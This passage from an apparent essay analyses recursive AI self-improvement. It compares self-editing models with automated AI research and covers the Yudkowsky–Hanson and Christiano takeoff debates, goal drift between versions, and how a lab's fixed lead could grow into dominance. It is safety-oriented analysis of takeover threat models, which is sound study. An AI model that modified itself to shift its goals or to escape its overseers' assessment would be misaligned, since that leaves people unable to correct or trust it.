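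An AI that continues as the changed system also can't judge the edit independently, because the edit may have altered the standards the AI uses to assess it. Automated research avoids this problem if the company keeps the old model running while it tests the new one. A self-editing system can do something similar by keeping a frozen copy of its earlier version, or by leaving the decision to an outside program, as SELFWRITE does. The safest way to modify a system in place is thus to separate the old version from the new one, as research automation already does.

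The old model must still be able to judge a more capable one. Neither loop can rely on that ability yet, because the weak-supervision methods that Anthropic's agents found did not transfer cleanly to production models.

### Could one project pull far ahead?

In 2008 Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson debated whether a single AI project could grow from a small start to overwhelming power before anyone caught up. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Yudkowsky works, published the debate as a book in 2013. Yudkowsky thought one project could do it, since a self-improving AI would find most of what it needed in its own design. Hanson expected improvements to accumulate gradually across many groups. In *Why all the fuss about recursive self-improvement?*, Soares and Bensinger sum up Hanson's position as "the power is in the culture", meaning that no single system could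 outstrip the rest of humanity.

Automated research looks more like Hanson's picture in the resources it needs. A company has to buy chips and electricity, pay skilled staff and earn enough to continue. It shares suppliers with its rivals, who learn of some of its discoveries through publications and departing employees. Anthropic withheld much of METR's evidence because the evidence could speed up other developers, which suggests that one company's methods would help the rest.

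These needs make a surprise from a tiny project unlikely, but they don't stop one large company from pulling ahead of the others. If two companies are on the same path and one is ahead by a fixed time, its advantage in ability is:

2^(lead time / doubling time)

If two companies' AI capabilities double every four months, a company with a six-month lead is 2.8 times as capable as its rival. If both later double every month, the same lead makes it 64 times as capable. The rival will reach that level six months later, but the leader may have used its advantage by then. Faster automated research could therefore produce the kind of dominance Yudkowsky feared, even though it started in the kind of economy Hanson described.

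In-place change is closer to Yudkowsky's picture. It needs little hardware, and its edits may not transfer to other models, so the benefits would tend to stay with whoever made them. However, a small group has to start with a model that someone else paid to train, and a few extra points on a mathematics test won't put the group ahead of that developer's next release. For a lasting lead, the group would need edits that keep producing large gains for months, which such edits have not done.

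*Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* recounts how the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano replaced Hanson as the main defender of gradual progress, partly because AI had advanced much faster than the brain uploading that Hanson's position relied on. Christiano still put the chance of a fast takeoff at about one in three. The two sides therefore disagree less than their labels suggest, and someone who expects gradual progress can still think a sudden lead is likely enough to prepare for.

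### How the loops might merge

Automated researchers could build a model that keeps learning and editing itself while in use. The arguments about self-modification within one model would then become important again, even if that loop had contributed little before.

In a 2022 essay, Soares and Bensinger answered critics who thought MIRI had wasted its time on self-improvement. They argue that the important conclusion was that a sufficiently capable AI would soon leave people far behind, not that a seed AI would arrive. They accept that seed AI had been Yudkowsky's leading guess, and that people then found ways to make capable AI without understanding intelligence. An AI with a complicated, messy mind might now invent dangerous technology before it could understand itself. But they also think the first AI able to reason generally could plausibly study its own architecture and gain a large boost.

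They cite AlphaZero, a program that surpassed human players by practising against itself, as evidence that AI can go beyond accumulated human knowledge without redesigning itself. The example supports their general conclusion, but much of AI research lacks the exact rules and instant, perfect scoring of board games.

According to a later review, the essay plays down how much MIRI had relied on seed AI. The organisation, then called the Singularity Institute, had planned to build one. This correction seems fair, and it means that the rise of opaque models counted against MIRI's expectations about how AI would develop, as well as against an example it used in arguments. It doesn't refute the broader claim that AI could improve AI very quickly.

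Christiano made a more substantial objection in reply to the essay. He expected AI to improve gradually at AI research, as at other work, and to speed up the research noticeably before it could do it alone. The improvements it made would look like ordinary research, and companies could share them. Anthropic's experience so far fits this description well. Soares answered that he and Yudkowsky had probably confused the point when self-improvement takes off with other points when AI suddenly gains important abilities. He also conceded that self-improvement is harder to start in a huge, opaque model than in a clean design, though he still expected some self-modification to play a part.

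Opaque models could themselves produce a clean design. *Won’t AIs fix their own flaws as they get smarter?*, from the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, suggests that an AI might learn to edit its own messy weights, or work out how to build a more comprehensible AI that can understand itself.

A less dramatic merger would need only a model that learns continually from its work. The concerns about short generation times and goals that drift between assessments would then apply again. Continual learning alone would not revive Yudkowsky's argument about insight, because a model can learn thousands of facts about a company's software without learning how its own memory works or getting better at changing it. That argument would apply in full only if the model could also understand and redesign the way it learns.

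Continual learning might not stay decentralised either. Suppose a company runs 1,000 copies of a model, and each learns from different projects for a month. Rather than test 1,000 slightly different systems, the company could pool what they have learned, as in Drexler's example of self-driving cars, and train one updated model to replace them all. That would turn much of the in-place learning back into research automation.

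Drexler sees no good reason to build a single powerful agent of this kind. *The Reality of Recursive Improvement* argues that open systems that people can steer would be just as useful and less risky. But a model that remembers last month's project is more valuable than one that has to start again, so companies will want models that learn on the job. The two loops could therefore plausibly merge, although the timing depends on discoveries that automated research hasn't yet made.

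The table gives a verdict on each argument as the evidence stands in December 2026.

| Argument | In-place self-modification | Research automation |
|---|---|---|
| Extendible methods | Open: direct editing is a new method, and its gains have soon faded | Strong: better training has repeatedly produced better models |
| Drive to self-improve | Not needed: people tell the system to edit itself | Not needed: companies supply the motive |
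| Reluctance to self-improve | Weak today: models edit themselves when asked | Weak today: models help to build successors when asked |
| Goal preservation | Applies: an edit can shift goals that no separate file records | Applies in a changed form: AI workers help to write the training that sets the successor's goals |
| Löbian obstacle | Applies only if the system demands proof | Applies only if the developer or the AI demands proof |
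| Trust in the next version | Easier for one edit, but small risks add up | Harder for each new model, but the old one can help to test it first |
| One project pulls far ahead | Possible in principle: edits are cheap and hard to transfer, but gains are too small so far | Plausible for a large company: a fixed lead in time becomes a larger lead in ability as progress speeds up |
| The loops merge | Would revive the concerns about speed and drift, and the argument from insight only if the model understood itself | Would probably have to come first, by producing a model that can learn or redesign itself |
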